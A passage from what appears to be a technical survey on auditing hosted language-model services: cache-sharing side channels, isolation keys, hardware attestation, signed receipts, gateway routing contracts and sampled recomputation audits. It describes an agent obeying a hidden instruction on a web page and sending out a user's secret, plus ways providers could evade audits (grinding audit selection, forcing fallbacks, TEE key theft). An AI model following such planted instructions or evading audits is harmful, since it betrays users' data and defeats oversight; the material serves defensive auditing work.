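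The 13 endpoints running at 16 bits had an average fidelity of 99.7. The six sold as 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on the competition. Gao and colleagues' summary gives 12.5 points as the largest gap in competition scores, but the lowest and highest scores in their results differ by only 9.5 points, or about three of the competition's 30 questions.

Gao and colleagues present the fidelity score as a way to detect undisclosed rounding. But the providers had labelled all six versions themselves, so the result shows only that the score separates known groups. The result also seems at odds with the tiny differences that Cai and colleagues found between most models and their 8-bit copies. This may be because a "Turbo" product differs in more than precision, or because long mathematical reasoning gives small errors more chances to matter. Cai and colleagues did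 find one drop of this kind, from 20.4% to 15.2%, on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

### Whether customers share a prefix cache

The cache scope in the clinic's record is "this clinic only". An evaluator with two accounts of its own can check an entry like this. A service returns the first token sooner when the opening of the prompt is already in the cache. If one account sends a long random text and the other then gets an unusually fast first token for the same text, the two probably share a cache. Because the text is random, no real customer could have sent it, and the audit reveals nothing about anyone else.

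In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters and collected 250 response times with a possible cache hit and 250 without. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tries.

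| Finding in autumn 2024 | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared between all customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate; Azure and OpenAI for a model that turns text into numbers for search |
| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic; OpenAI for its chat model |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together; Azure for its chat model |

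Gu and colleagues told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The "not detected" results are weaker evidence than the others, because a provider may have had no cache or its router may have sent the two requests to different servers.

A gateway can undo the provider's separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter. It used timing and the cached-token counts that some providers return with each answer.

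| Two different accounts, connected | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the provider | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Through OpenRouter, default settings | Shared in 100% of requests | Shared, according to timing | Shared in 4.8% of requests |
| Through OpenRouter, each with its own provider key | Separate | Separate | Separate |

By default, OpenRouter forwarded everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider saw one large customer. The OpenAI result rests on about 12 of 250 requests, below the 50% Fahey had set as the standard for detection. But the prompts were random, so even a few hits are hard to explain without some sharing.

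Direct access and gateway access differ in many ways, so Fahey's comparison can't establish exactly where the separation is lost. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) traced the customer's identity through five open-source gateways. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and with a shared credential, all five let one customer's requests read another's cache at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sun and colleagues then tested 28 models on OpenRouter and found cache sharing between accounts for 12, which carried 33.7% of the traffic they considered.

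### Isolation keys

A gateway could open a separate account with the provider for each customer, but providers limit how many it can have. Anthropic, for example, separates caches by workspace on its direct service and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

The alternative is an *isolation key*, a value that the gateway derives from the customer's verified identity and the engine uses as the cache salt described in the first section. The key has to reach the cache on every path a request can take. Sun and colleagues found that when one gateway forwarded requests to another, the inner one could overwrite the key and restore the sharing. The clinic therefore needs to test the fallback to provider B as well as the usual route to provider A.

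Isolation makes a service somewhat slower and more expensive, because customers can no longer reuse each other's results. Much of that reuse comes from public text at the start of prompts, such as the standard instructions of a coding tool. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests and estimated that costs would rise by only 1.7% to 2.5% if customers shared this text and the key applied only to what followed, which seems a small price for a service that handles medical messages.

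### Why hiding cache hits gives up the savings

Some researchers have proposed sharing one cache among all users and hiding the hits, usually by delaying fast responses until they look like slow ones. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that a hit still changes the timing of other requests. When a hit lets an engine skip work, the engine starts the next request at once, so every request waiting behind the hit finishes sooner, even if the response to the hit is delayed. On an idle test server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

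Random delays on every response help only if they are very long. To reduce an observer's advantage to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to add average delays of 9 to 16 times the time saved. (The advantage here is the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones.)

They also prove that the problem can't be engineered away. Suppose a customer's experience is exactly the same whether or not other people's text is in the cache. Then the customer can't learn anything about that text, but can't be getting faster answers because of it either. More generally, let ε be the largest advantage that the service allows, *k* the number of other accounts that have sent a text, and *R* the range of the customer's possible waiting times. The average time the customer saves from their use of the text satisfies

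saving ≤ R × k × ε

If waits range from 0 to 1 second, three other accounts have sent the text and ε is 0.01, the customer saves at most 0.03 seconds on average. At ε = 0 the customer saves no time, and only the provider can benefit, because idle chips use less energy. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other. Their experiments used test servers and replayed traffic, so they don't show how much an outsider could learn from any commercial service.

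In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) are more optimistic about delays. Their system lets customers share a cache and delays responses only after requests have included many different continuations of the same sensitive opening. With this system in place, three published methods of reconstructing prompts did about as well as guessing. The system handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as isolation did.

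The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yan and Zhang protect the timing of the suspicious request, but the chips still serve other requests at full speed, and Sun and Xiao found the signal there. Reconstructing a prompt takes many attempts, which Mirage can count, but checking whether someone recently sent a particular text may take only one. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, so this is an inference. Isolation keys are the safer choice for a clinic, where the existence of a particular letter can be sensitive.

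### How long a result lasts

Outside tests can show that two endpoints behave differently, or that two accounts share a cache on a particular path, but they don't identify the replica, chip or region that served a request. A cache hit between two unrelated accounts is strong evidence that isolation has failed, but a miss could just mean that the entry had expired. If a service declines a harmful test prompt, the evaluator often can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

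The cache audits show how quickly such findings go out of date. In autumn 2024, Gu and colleagues found that Fireworks shared its cache between all customers, and they detected no caching at Groq. About a year later, Fahey found that Fireworks kept separate caches for customers who connected directly. By then Groq had a cache, which OpenRouter's customers shared.

The best evidence on how often models change comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They compare a service's responses with its own earlier ones, which also works for models with secret weights. Their software sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little from request to request, so the test compares averages over ten requests from each period. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single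 step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the two-sample test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for customers of black-box services and focuses mainly on making repeated checks cheap.

Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. The rate was about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, another host of open-weight models. If changes come at random, the chance of at least one within 90 days is

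1 − e^(−rate × 90/365)

or about 42% at Fireworks and 18% at Chutes. Many of these changes may be too small to affect a benchmark score, since the method also reacts to new software or chips. An evaluator could use it as a trigger, checking every hour and repeating the expensive tests only when the probabilities move.

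## Hardware attestation and signed receipts

Outside tests may show that provider B's answers have changed without showing which weights produced them. Provider B's manifest lists the weights, but a dishonest provider could copy the expected hash into the manifest and load a different file. With hardware attestation, software that the provider isn't supposed to be able to alter produces the hash, and a chip signs the result. In 2026, researchers applied attestation to gateways, private weights and logs of what a service does with its users' data.

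### The four steps of attestation

Suppose provider B runs its model inside a trusted execution environment. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the usual procedure:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software in it. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The evaluator sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
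3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks that the nonce is the right one, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

An evaluator can calculate the approved values independently if the software is open source and its build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. If the software is proprietary, the evaluator learns only that software with a certain hash is running, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*.

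The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report. WhatsApp can summarise encrypted messages inside trusted execution environments, so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Before this feature launched, the security company Trail of Bits found that the attestation reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one protected server once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the report.

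The report must also be tied to the customer's connection. Otherwise an impostor could forward a genuine report from provider B's machine, attach its own encryption key, and read everything the customer sent. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for private model services, the server creates its keys inside the protected area, and the signed report includes a hash of the public key and a nonce. The customer recalculates this hash before sending a prompt.

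### From the launch measurement to the weights

The measurement in step 1 covers the software that starts, but a server often loads its weights afterwards from a disk outside the protected area. To cover the weights, the hardware measures the program that loads them, and that program hashes the weights file as it reads it and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. The evaluator can trust this hash after checking the program that calculated it.

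One place to put the hash is a register that software can add to but can't reset while the machine runs. Each addition replaces the register's value with

new value = H(old value ‖ new entry)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If the loader reads a second weights file, the register changes again, and an evaluator who has the log of entries can recalculate the final value and see both files. Imamura describes Linux software that records files in this way as a protected machine opens them. A policy on the machine sets which files it covers, and the evaluator can then apply rules to the log, such as rejecting a library version with a known flaw.

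Hashing a very large file takes time, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the model weights once at startup and reuses the result in every later attestation. This is sensible, but the evaluator then has to confirm from the program's code that the server can't swap the weights without hashing them again.

When the weights are secret, the evaluator can't calculate the expected hash, but it can check that the service still reports the same hash months after a test. A 4-bit copy stored as its own file would have a different hash. However, a server could hash the 16-bit file and then round the weights as it loads them, so the hash would match even though the model ran at lower precision. The evidence therefore has to include the engine's settings too.

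Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, makes the same argument about the software that picks each token. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend drug A or drug B. The server can add ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, to the model's score for A and ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, to its score for B. Users will then get A 80% of the time. Camargo proves that this output is identical to that of a different model that prefers A, so nobody can tell from the answers whether the preference comes from the weights or the server.

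The remedy Camargo proposes is an *attested inference policy*, a signature over several hashes at once:

R = Sign(H(weights), H(policy), H(sampler), H(code), time)

In Camargo's proposal, the policy covers any rules that adjust the model's internal activity, its token scores or its finished text, and the sampler covers settings such as temperature. Recording the sampler settings would close a gap in the manifests that Su and colleagues tested, which did not detect a change of temperature. Camargo also wants providers to sign every policy change and keep a log that exposes later edits. The proposal is conceptual, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers recommendations.

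### Protected mode on the GPU

Graphics chips (GPUs) need protection as well as the processor, because they do most of a large model's arithmetic. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode with its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this mode starts. The GPU boots into a protected state and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. It releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed, so a server that fails them can't begin protected work.

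An operator could still leave the mode off and start an ordinary server. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a design in which the protected software on the processor must first obtain a signed token from the GPU showing that the GPU has the expected configuration. The provider can enforce this by writing the startup program to exit if the token is missing or wrong. Since the measurement covers the startup program, an evaluator can confirm afterwards that the check was there. Deployments do not always include such a check. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, WhatsApp's system at first performed no security checks on its Nvidia GPUs.

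OpenPcc also has the customer's software do the checking. Intel's attestation service examines the evidence from the processor and the GPU together and issues one signed token. The customer's software verifies the signature, the hash of the server's key, and a list of claims, including the firmware measurement, the GPU model, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is off. The list is weak for an evaluator because it has no entry for a hash of the weights and allows machines whose security status is "out of date".

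### What protection costs

Attestation is practical only if it doesn't slow a service too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured losses of about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight, for a model of 229 billion weights. They measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection works.

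The same hardware lost 30% to 40% with unsuitable software settings. Protected mode encrypts every command that the processor sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token-generation step, each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, each step took only 1.04 times as long. This optimisation can also stop a safeguard written in Python from running, so a provider that turns on protected mode has a new reason to check that its safeguards still run.

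*OpenPcc* reports the cost of a whole service, with a model of 8 billion weights on one H100. Compared with the same service unprotected, users waited a median of 6.73% longer for the first token, and generation was a median of 3.78% slower. The worst case was a single 32-token prompt, where the wait rose by 28.9%. Producing the attestation token takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one. If *N* requests use the same token, the cost per request in milliseconds is

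2,032 / N + 1.53

which comes to about 22 ms for 100 requests and 3.6 ms for 1,000. The gateway keeps a token for up to five minutes. Reuse makes attestation cheap, but the customer's check is then up to five minutes old. If someone stole the server's private key, they could impersonate the server until the token expired.

### A gateway bound by a contract

A protected model server doesn't help if the gateway can send the clinic's messages elsewhere. The gateway chooses the provider and writes the log, so it could use a cheaper model or leave a fallback out of the log. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers that found malicious code in some responses and one theft from a researcher's wallet.

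Wang and Tian split the gateway into two parts. One manages accounts, quotas and storage, and receives messages only in encrypted form. The other runs in a trusted execution environment, where it decrypts each request, calls a provider and signs a receipt. The customer approves the measurement of this program once. The rules about providers arrive separately with each request, so the operator can add a provider or change a price without changing the program.

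These rules form a contract:

C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

R is the set of routes the customer allows, each with a provider, model name, account and exact web endpoint. R₀ contains the routes where a request may start. F lists the permitted fallbacks, each with the kinds of failure that allow it. *k* is the maximum number of attempts, and *h* is the hash of a price list. The operator signs a policy in the same form, and the program permits only what both policies allow. If the operator permits five attempts and the customer two, the limit is two.

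Suppose the clinic's contract requires a request to start at provider A and allows provider B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout. Wang and Tian run five cases through such a contract:

| What happened | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is the permitted start |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | The timeout allows the fallback |
| B succeeded, with no attempt at A | Reject | A request may not start at B |
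| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Reject | This kind of failure doesn't allow the fallback |
| A timed out, then B succeeded at a different endpoint | Reject | The endpoint isn't the one in the contract |

A simple list of approved providers would have let all five through. The contract also catches a gateway that hides a fallback. If the operator deletes A's timeout from the record, the request appears to have started at B, and the customer's software rejects it. When Wang and Tian tested this case, the answer arrived normally but failed the check.

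The operator can still get around the order of providers. It controls the network outside the protected program, so it could slow the traffic to A until A times out, which makes the fallback to B legitimate. The clinic would see an unusual number of timeouts in its receipts but couldn't tell from them whether A was overloaded or the gateway was delaying the traffic.

The program passes the answer on piece by piece and keeps a running hash of it. It can switch providers only before the first piece, so an answer never combines text from two providers. When the answer ends, the program signs the list of attempts, the hash of the answer, the token counts and the price. The customer's software hashes what it received and accepts the receipt only if the two hashes match. If the receipt is missing, the answer remains unconfirmed.

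The price follows from the token counts. If *i* tokens went in, *c* of them from the cache, and *o* came out, with prices per million tokens of λᵢ, λ_c and λₒ, then

price = [λᵢ(i − c) + λ_c c + λₒ o] / 10⁶

The clinic's example record lists 1,912 input tokens, 1,536 of them cached, and 240 output tokens. At invented prices of $2 per million for uncached input, $0.20 for cached input and $8 for output, the message costs about 0.3 cents. An overcharge by the gateway would be obvious, but the provider supplies the token counts, and the receipt doesn't show whether they are correct.

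### How much of the gateway has run for real

Wang and Tian compared their gateway with a plain one on a single desktop computer, using a simulated provider. With one request at a time, their gateway added 0.442 ms of latency at the 95th percentile. Its peak throughput was 10,650 requests per second, 79% of the plain gateway's. These figures include the encryption, signing and checking, but not the overhead of the protected hardware.

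Wang and Tian also ran the gateway in Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment and sent 30 live requests to a real service under the model name gpt-5.5. All 30 produced a receipt that the customer's software accepted. The ordinary half of the gateway stored no request text, response text or provider password, which makes the receipts a practical content-free record. The receipts do contain hashes of the text, which can reveal something about it, as a later section explains. Thirty requests are enough to show that the parts work together, but each live contract allowed only one route, so they tested the fallback rules only against the simulated provider.

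The model provider is outside the protected boundary. The gateway's program can prove that it connected to provider B's genuine endpoint, requested a model by name and received this answer, but it cannot observe how B handled the request. If B used a 4-bit copy or skipped its output filter, the receipt would look the same, because it contains the model's name but no hash of the weights. In the clinic's record, such a receipt would replace the gateway's unsupported claims about the route and the fallback, but the record would still rely on provider B's claims about the replica, precision, cache scope and filter outcome.

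### Receipts without special hardware

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a simpler receipt that a provider could add to its existing interface. The provider, or another party the customer trusts, signs a statement that a particular response belongs to a particular request. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it examined failed a test of the model's identity. Signed responses from the official provider would have let the researchers show where their data came from.

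Some middleware makes harmless changes to a request, such as adding a tracking number, and a hash of the whole request would then no longer match. AEX therefore lets the customer choose which fields the signature covers. If the customer names the fields, the signature also records which of them were empty. For example, if the clinic lists "tools" as a protected field but sends no tools, the check fails when an intermediary adds one.

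For answers that arrive in pieces, AEX uses a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each piece *i*, with its own hash Hᵢ, extends it:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Removing, reordering or altering any piece changes the final value. The provider can also sign the chain partway through. If it last signed after piece 40 and the connection breaks after piece 50, the customer can still prove that the first 40 were genuine. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the answer, for example to remove a name, it signs a receipt linking the original version to the new one, and the partial signatures no longer apply.

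Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't establish which weights ran, on what hardware, or whether the provider added a hidden prompt, and that a dishonest signer can sign false statements. Wang and Tian's receipts link a request to a response in much the same way, but the signing key is inside an attested program that the operator can't easily alter. AEX is easier to adopt because it needs no special hardware, and it suits an evaluator who trusts the provider but worries about intermediaries.

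### Certifying private weights

Matching hashes of secret weights show that a model hasn't changed, but not whether it was good in the first place. Imamura's *attestable audit* is meant to provide evidence of quality without publishing the weights. The developer gives the weights to an auditing program inside a trusted execution environment. The program is public, so anyone can check its measurement. It runs a test, such as a benchmark of resistance to malicious instructions, and the hardware signs a certificate containing the hash of the weights, the test settings and the score.

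Later the developer deploys the same weights on an open-source server inside another protected area. The server hashes the weights it loads, and the evaluator compares this hash with the one in the certificate. If they match, the deployed weights are the ones that got the score. For proprietary programs, a second protected program also compiles the source code and certifies which source produced which file.

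The developer chooses which certificates to show. Suppose the test has a sampling error of 2 points and the developer runs 20 versions of it with different questions. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 3.7 points above the model's true level, and the certificate for that run will be genuine. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates prescribe the test settings in advance. An evaluator could also fix the questions.

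Imamura's prototype runs inside an Intel protected area, where it checks only Python programs for syntax errors and common security flaws and produces a valid signed report. Running a benchmark on a large model would need protected GPUs, and Imamura hasn't built that version. A certificate for the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the temperature or the filters, so the evaluator would have to verify those in the server's own evidence.

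### Logging what leaves the protected area

A protected service may still send users' data elsewhere. An AI agent has to contact outside services to search the web, and a provider may want flagged conversations for safety review. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system called CORDE for such cases. Before any user data leaves the protected area, the service must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. If it can't write the record, it doesn't send the data.

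In the demonstration, a user tells an agent a secret and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent follows it. Its answer gives only the opening hours, but the log records the outgoing request, including the secret.

The log runs in its own trusted execution environment, but a provider could still run two logs with identical software, write the disclosures to one and show users the other. Both would pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by giving each log a unique key. The service reports the key of the log it writes to, and the user checks that the records come from the log with that key. Each user's records are also numbered consecutively, and the log signs the latest number together with a nonce from the user, so a missing record shows up as a gap.

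The delay added 0.44% to task time, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, over 723 agent tasks that averaged 18.5 calls to outside services each. All 13,402 calls that the outside services received matched a record in the log.

The log contains the exact text sent out, so it isn't content-free. An evaluator can send invented messages and read the log entries they produce, which is probably the best direct evidence of whether a service sends patients' data to anyone else. For real patients, the clinic could share only the recipient, time and reason of each entry.

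### Settings outside the measurement

All these designs depend on the measurement covering everything that affects the software's behaviour. In WhatsApp's system it didn't. Besides the missing random value, Trail of Bits found other ways for an attacker to pass attestation while breaking the protection:

| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could have made it run extra code, for example to copy messages | The software rejects dangerous settings and unusual characters |
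| The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | The host machine could have presented fake devices that read protected memory | The startup program verifies the tables, and altering them changes the measurement |
| The system believed the firmware's own statement of its security updates | Old, compromised firmware could have posed as new | The user's phone reads the update level from a certificate signed by the chip maker |

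The audit found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four, and it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits expects other deployments to have similar flaws and advises treating any data outside the measurement as hostile. An evaluator could ask a provider for a list of everything the server reads after it starts. That list should include the chat template and the sampling settings, because changing either altered a large share of the outputs in Su and colleagues' experiments.

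### When the approved software is wrong

Attestation identifies the software but does not measure its quality. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for attested gateways, points out that a measurement indicates good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it. Few outsiders can do this for commercial services. *OpenPcc* compares several designs and finds that Google and Anthropic have published neither programs nor source code for theirs, while Apple publishes its programs but only part of the source.

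The compiler bug Anthropic reported in 2025 would have passed attestation, because the faulty compiler was the one Anthropic intended to use. The routing error could have passed both attestation and a manifest check, because the wrong servers were also running approved software. An evaluator should therefore compare each response with the measurement for the service it is testing, not with a list of everything the provider runs.

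Software can also do the wrong thing without having a bug. Bicakci proposes signed records for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. Each record links the submitted file, the cleaned version that the model read, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An applicant who appeals could prove that the agency used the declared rules, but would need other evidence to show that the rules were unfair. Camargo likewise cautions that a signature on an attested inference policy that favours one drug company proves only that the policy ran.

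### Physical access and the chip maker

Every signature in this chain depends on the chip maker, which issues the certificates and designs the isolation. OpenPcc objects to Apple's service because Apple both runs it and makes the chips that attest to it. With Intel, AMD or Nvidia hardware, the company that vouches for the machine is usually not the one running the model.

The isolation itself has failed repeatedly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel's or AMD's protected environments in 2023, in 2024 and in February 2025. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses equipment costing less than $1,000 and can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key could run a model on unprotected GPUs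 and still produce valid reports. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media.

Physical attacks are a serious problem for evaluators because the party they are checking may own the servers. Wang and Tian, *PAL*M* and Imamura all exclude such attacks from their threat models. Imamura recommends running the auditing program at a cloud company with no interest in the result, in a data centre that the developer can't enter. The same reasoning suggests giving more weight to attestation from provider B if it rents its machines than if it owns them.

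A key stolen from one machine can also affect unrelated services. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system would accept a report from any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could have used a chip compromised elsewhere. Meta has since restricted which chips the system trusts, and it now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. The remaining risk is physical attacks on the listed machines, mostly by Meta or its data-centre staff.

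TEE.fail does little to weaken attestation as a check for honest mistakes, such as a provider loading the wrong file, because extracting a signing key is a deliberate act. Evaluators should still save the chip's identity and security-update level with each result. If the chip maker withdraws its approval of a compromised version, certificates issued under that version stop verifying, and the evaluator will need these records to identify which of its 400 test messages to send again.

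## Checking sampled requests later: commitments, proofs and recomputation

Someone who extracts a signing key from one of provider B's servers can forge that server's attestation reports. An evaluator can get a different kind of evidence if B commits to each computation before it can know which ones a verifier will check. While answering a request, B records enough to repeat the computation and immediately sends out a hash of the record. Later the verifier picks a few requests at random, and B has to show that the record for each one fits the model it advertises. The verifier holds only hashes for the other requests and never needs their text.

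### Why the commitment comes first

Without an early commitment, a provider could answer customers with a cheap model and run the one it claims to serve only when someone asks for evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) identifies this gap in SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the provider, on request, calculates a secret function of the model's internal activity. The calculation happens after the answer has gone out, so a correct result doesn't show which model produced the answer.

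The random choice also has to come after the commitment, and from someone other than the provider. Many protocols instead derive the choice by hashing the commitment, which saves waiting for a message from the verifier. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows how a provider could abuse this shortcut. The provider fakes part of a computation, commits to it, works out which parts the verifier would check, and starts again if the fake is among them. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a provider with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection on each attempt would need about three and a half hours on average.

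As a remedy, Lim and Yong propose that an outside service record exactly one commitment per request before the verifier releases the random number that determines the choice. A provider could still refuse to respond after seeing an unfavorable choice, so the verifier should count a refusal as a failure.

### How many requests to check

Suppose that provider B serves a share *f* of requests wrongly and the verifier checks a share *q* at random. A given request is both wrong and checked with probability *fq*. After *n* requests, the chance that the verifier has caught at least one is

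P(detect) = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

With f = 0.1, q = 0.001 and n = 50,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The invented clinic sends 5,000 messages a week, so reaching 99% would take ten weeks and about 50 checks. After one week the chance would be 39%.

The verifier samples from all the committed requests, so the chance of catching faults doesn't depend on how they are spread across servers. If 5,000 of the 50,000 requests are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. An evaluator who sends test messages, by contrast, can miss a fault entirely if sticky routing keeps them on a healthy server.

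Rare faults are much harder to catch. Fifty checks would have had only a 33% chance of finding Anthropic's 2025 routing error while it affected 0.8% of requests. The number of checks matters far more than the share of requests checked. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%, whether the service handled 50,000 requests or 50 billion. Sampling therefore adds much less work per request served for a large provider than for a small one.

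### Re-running a request on a different machine

The formula assumes that a check always detects a wrong answer, but in practice a check must also avoid flagging honest providers. An honest re-run can differ slightly from the original if the batch size or chip changes. The verifier therefore has to measure the difference between the two computations and decide how much to allow.

*DiFR* (2025) describes two such measurements for a verifier who has the weights and the text. The first compares the provider's tokens with those the verifier's copy generates with the same random seed. It reliably detects misconfigurations with 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or 21 to 42 summaries of the clinic's typical length, but gives one result for the whole batch. The second compares fingerprints of the model's internal activity. It can detect small rounding errors from a single token and doesn't need the seed, but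 the provider must record and send the fingerprints.

Serving engines usually pick tokens with a seeded random number generator, and the verifier's copy must advance at the same points as the provider's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, another program for running models. When its settings leave only one candidate token, Ollama picks that token without advancing the generator. If the verifier's software does advance its generator, later tokens can differ even though the provider did nothing wrong.

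A verifier can use these methods on an open-weight model, or on a closed one if the provider lets the verifier work inside the company. An outside evaluator of a closed model needs the provider to do the comparison and prove that it did so correctly.

### IMMACULATE

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose such an audit, which works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its model at full precision.
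2. For every request, the server logs the scores from which it chose each token. It returns a hash of this log together with the answer and the token count. The log takes about 1 KB per token, or roughly 240 KB for the clinic's example summary.
3. The auditor sends prompts as an ordinary customer would. As soon as an answer arrives, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof.
4. A proving program re-runs the published model at full precision and measures how far its scores are from the logged ones.

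In the fourth step, the program forces the re-run to follow the tokens of the original answer. Otherwise one different token could lead to an entirely different text, making the comparison meaningless. The distance at each token is the total variation distance between two sets of token probabilities, as in Su and colleagues' theorem. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, ordinary 16-bit serving produced a distance above 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. This rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit version and 11% when the server secretly ran the 8-billion-weight model. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens are over the limit.

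The proof reveals only the distances, so the weights and the log stay secret. In the prototype, the proving program runs in an Intel trusted execution environment, so the auditor still has to trust Intel for the few requests it checks. The GPUs that serve customers need no such protection.

If a check catches only a share *d* of the wrong answers, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fqd)ⁿ. The table uses the lowest catch rates that Guo and colleagues measured, and assumes that the provider cheats on 10% of requests:

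| What the provider does | Caught per check | Chance of detection after 50,000 requests, 0.1% checked | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, if checks were perfect | 100% | 99% | 29 |
| Swaps in a smaller model | 42% (up to 99%) | 88% | 70 |
| Serves 8 bits instead of 16 | 1.3% (up to 10.3%) | 6% | 2,303 |

The clinic alone could hardly detect the 8-bit version, but a body that audits on behalf of many customers could. If B used 8 bits for every request, rather than one in ten, about 229 checks would be enough.

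False alarms are rarer, but their rate is less certain. Guo and colleagues set their limits so that fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers would fail. They had only a few thousand honest answers, none of which failed, so they estimated this rate with a statistical model of rare events. They propose running 3,000 audits a day and allowing up to three flags. Even at the lowest catch rate in the table, a provider that serves 10% of requests at 8 bits has about a 55% chance of getting more than three flags on a given day. At that rate, its chance of staying within the allowance every day for a month is about one in 20 billion.

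Logging reduces throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, though on a cheaper processor. Running 3,000 audits a day would add negligible machine time for a service that answers billions of requests a day, but for one that answers a million, it would take more machine time than serving the customers.

IMMACULATE can also check bills, because its proof tests whether the provider's token count matches the committed log. The gateway receipts that Wang and Tian designed can't confirm that count. Guo and colleagues argue that inventing hidden tokens amounts to running a different model, so the same distances should expose it, but they didn't test this.

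The design assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor. A customer could avoid relying on this assumption by demanding proofs for a random selection of its own past requests, since the provider would have answered them before anyone chose which to check. The customer could then tell the evaluator only how many passed.

### Proving a computation mathematically

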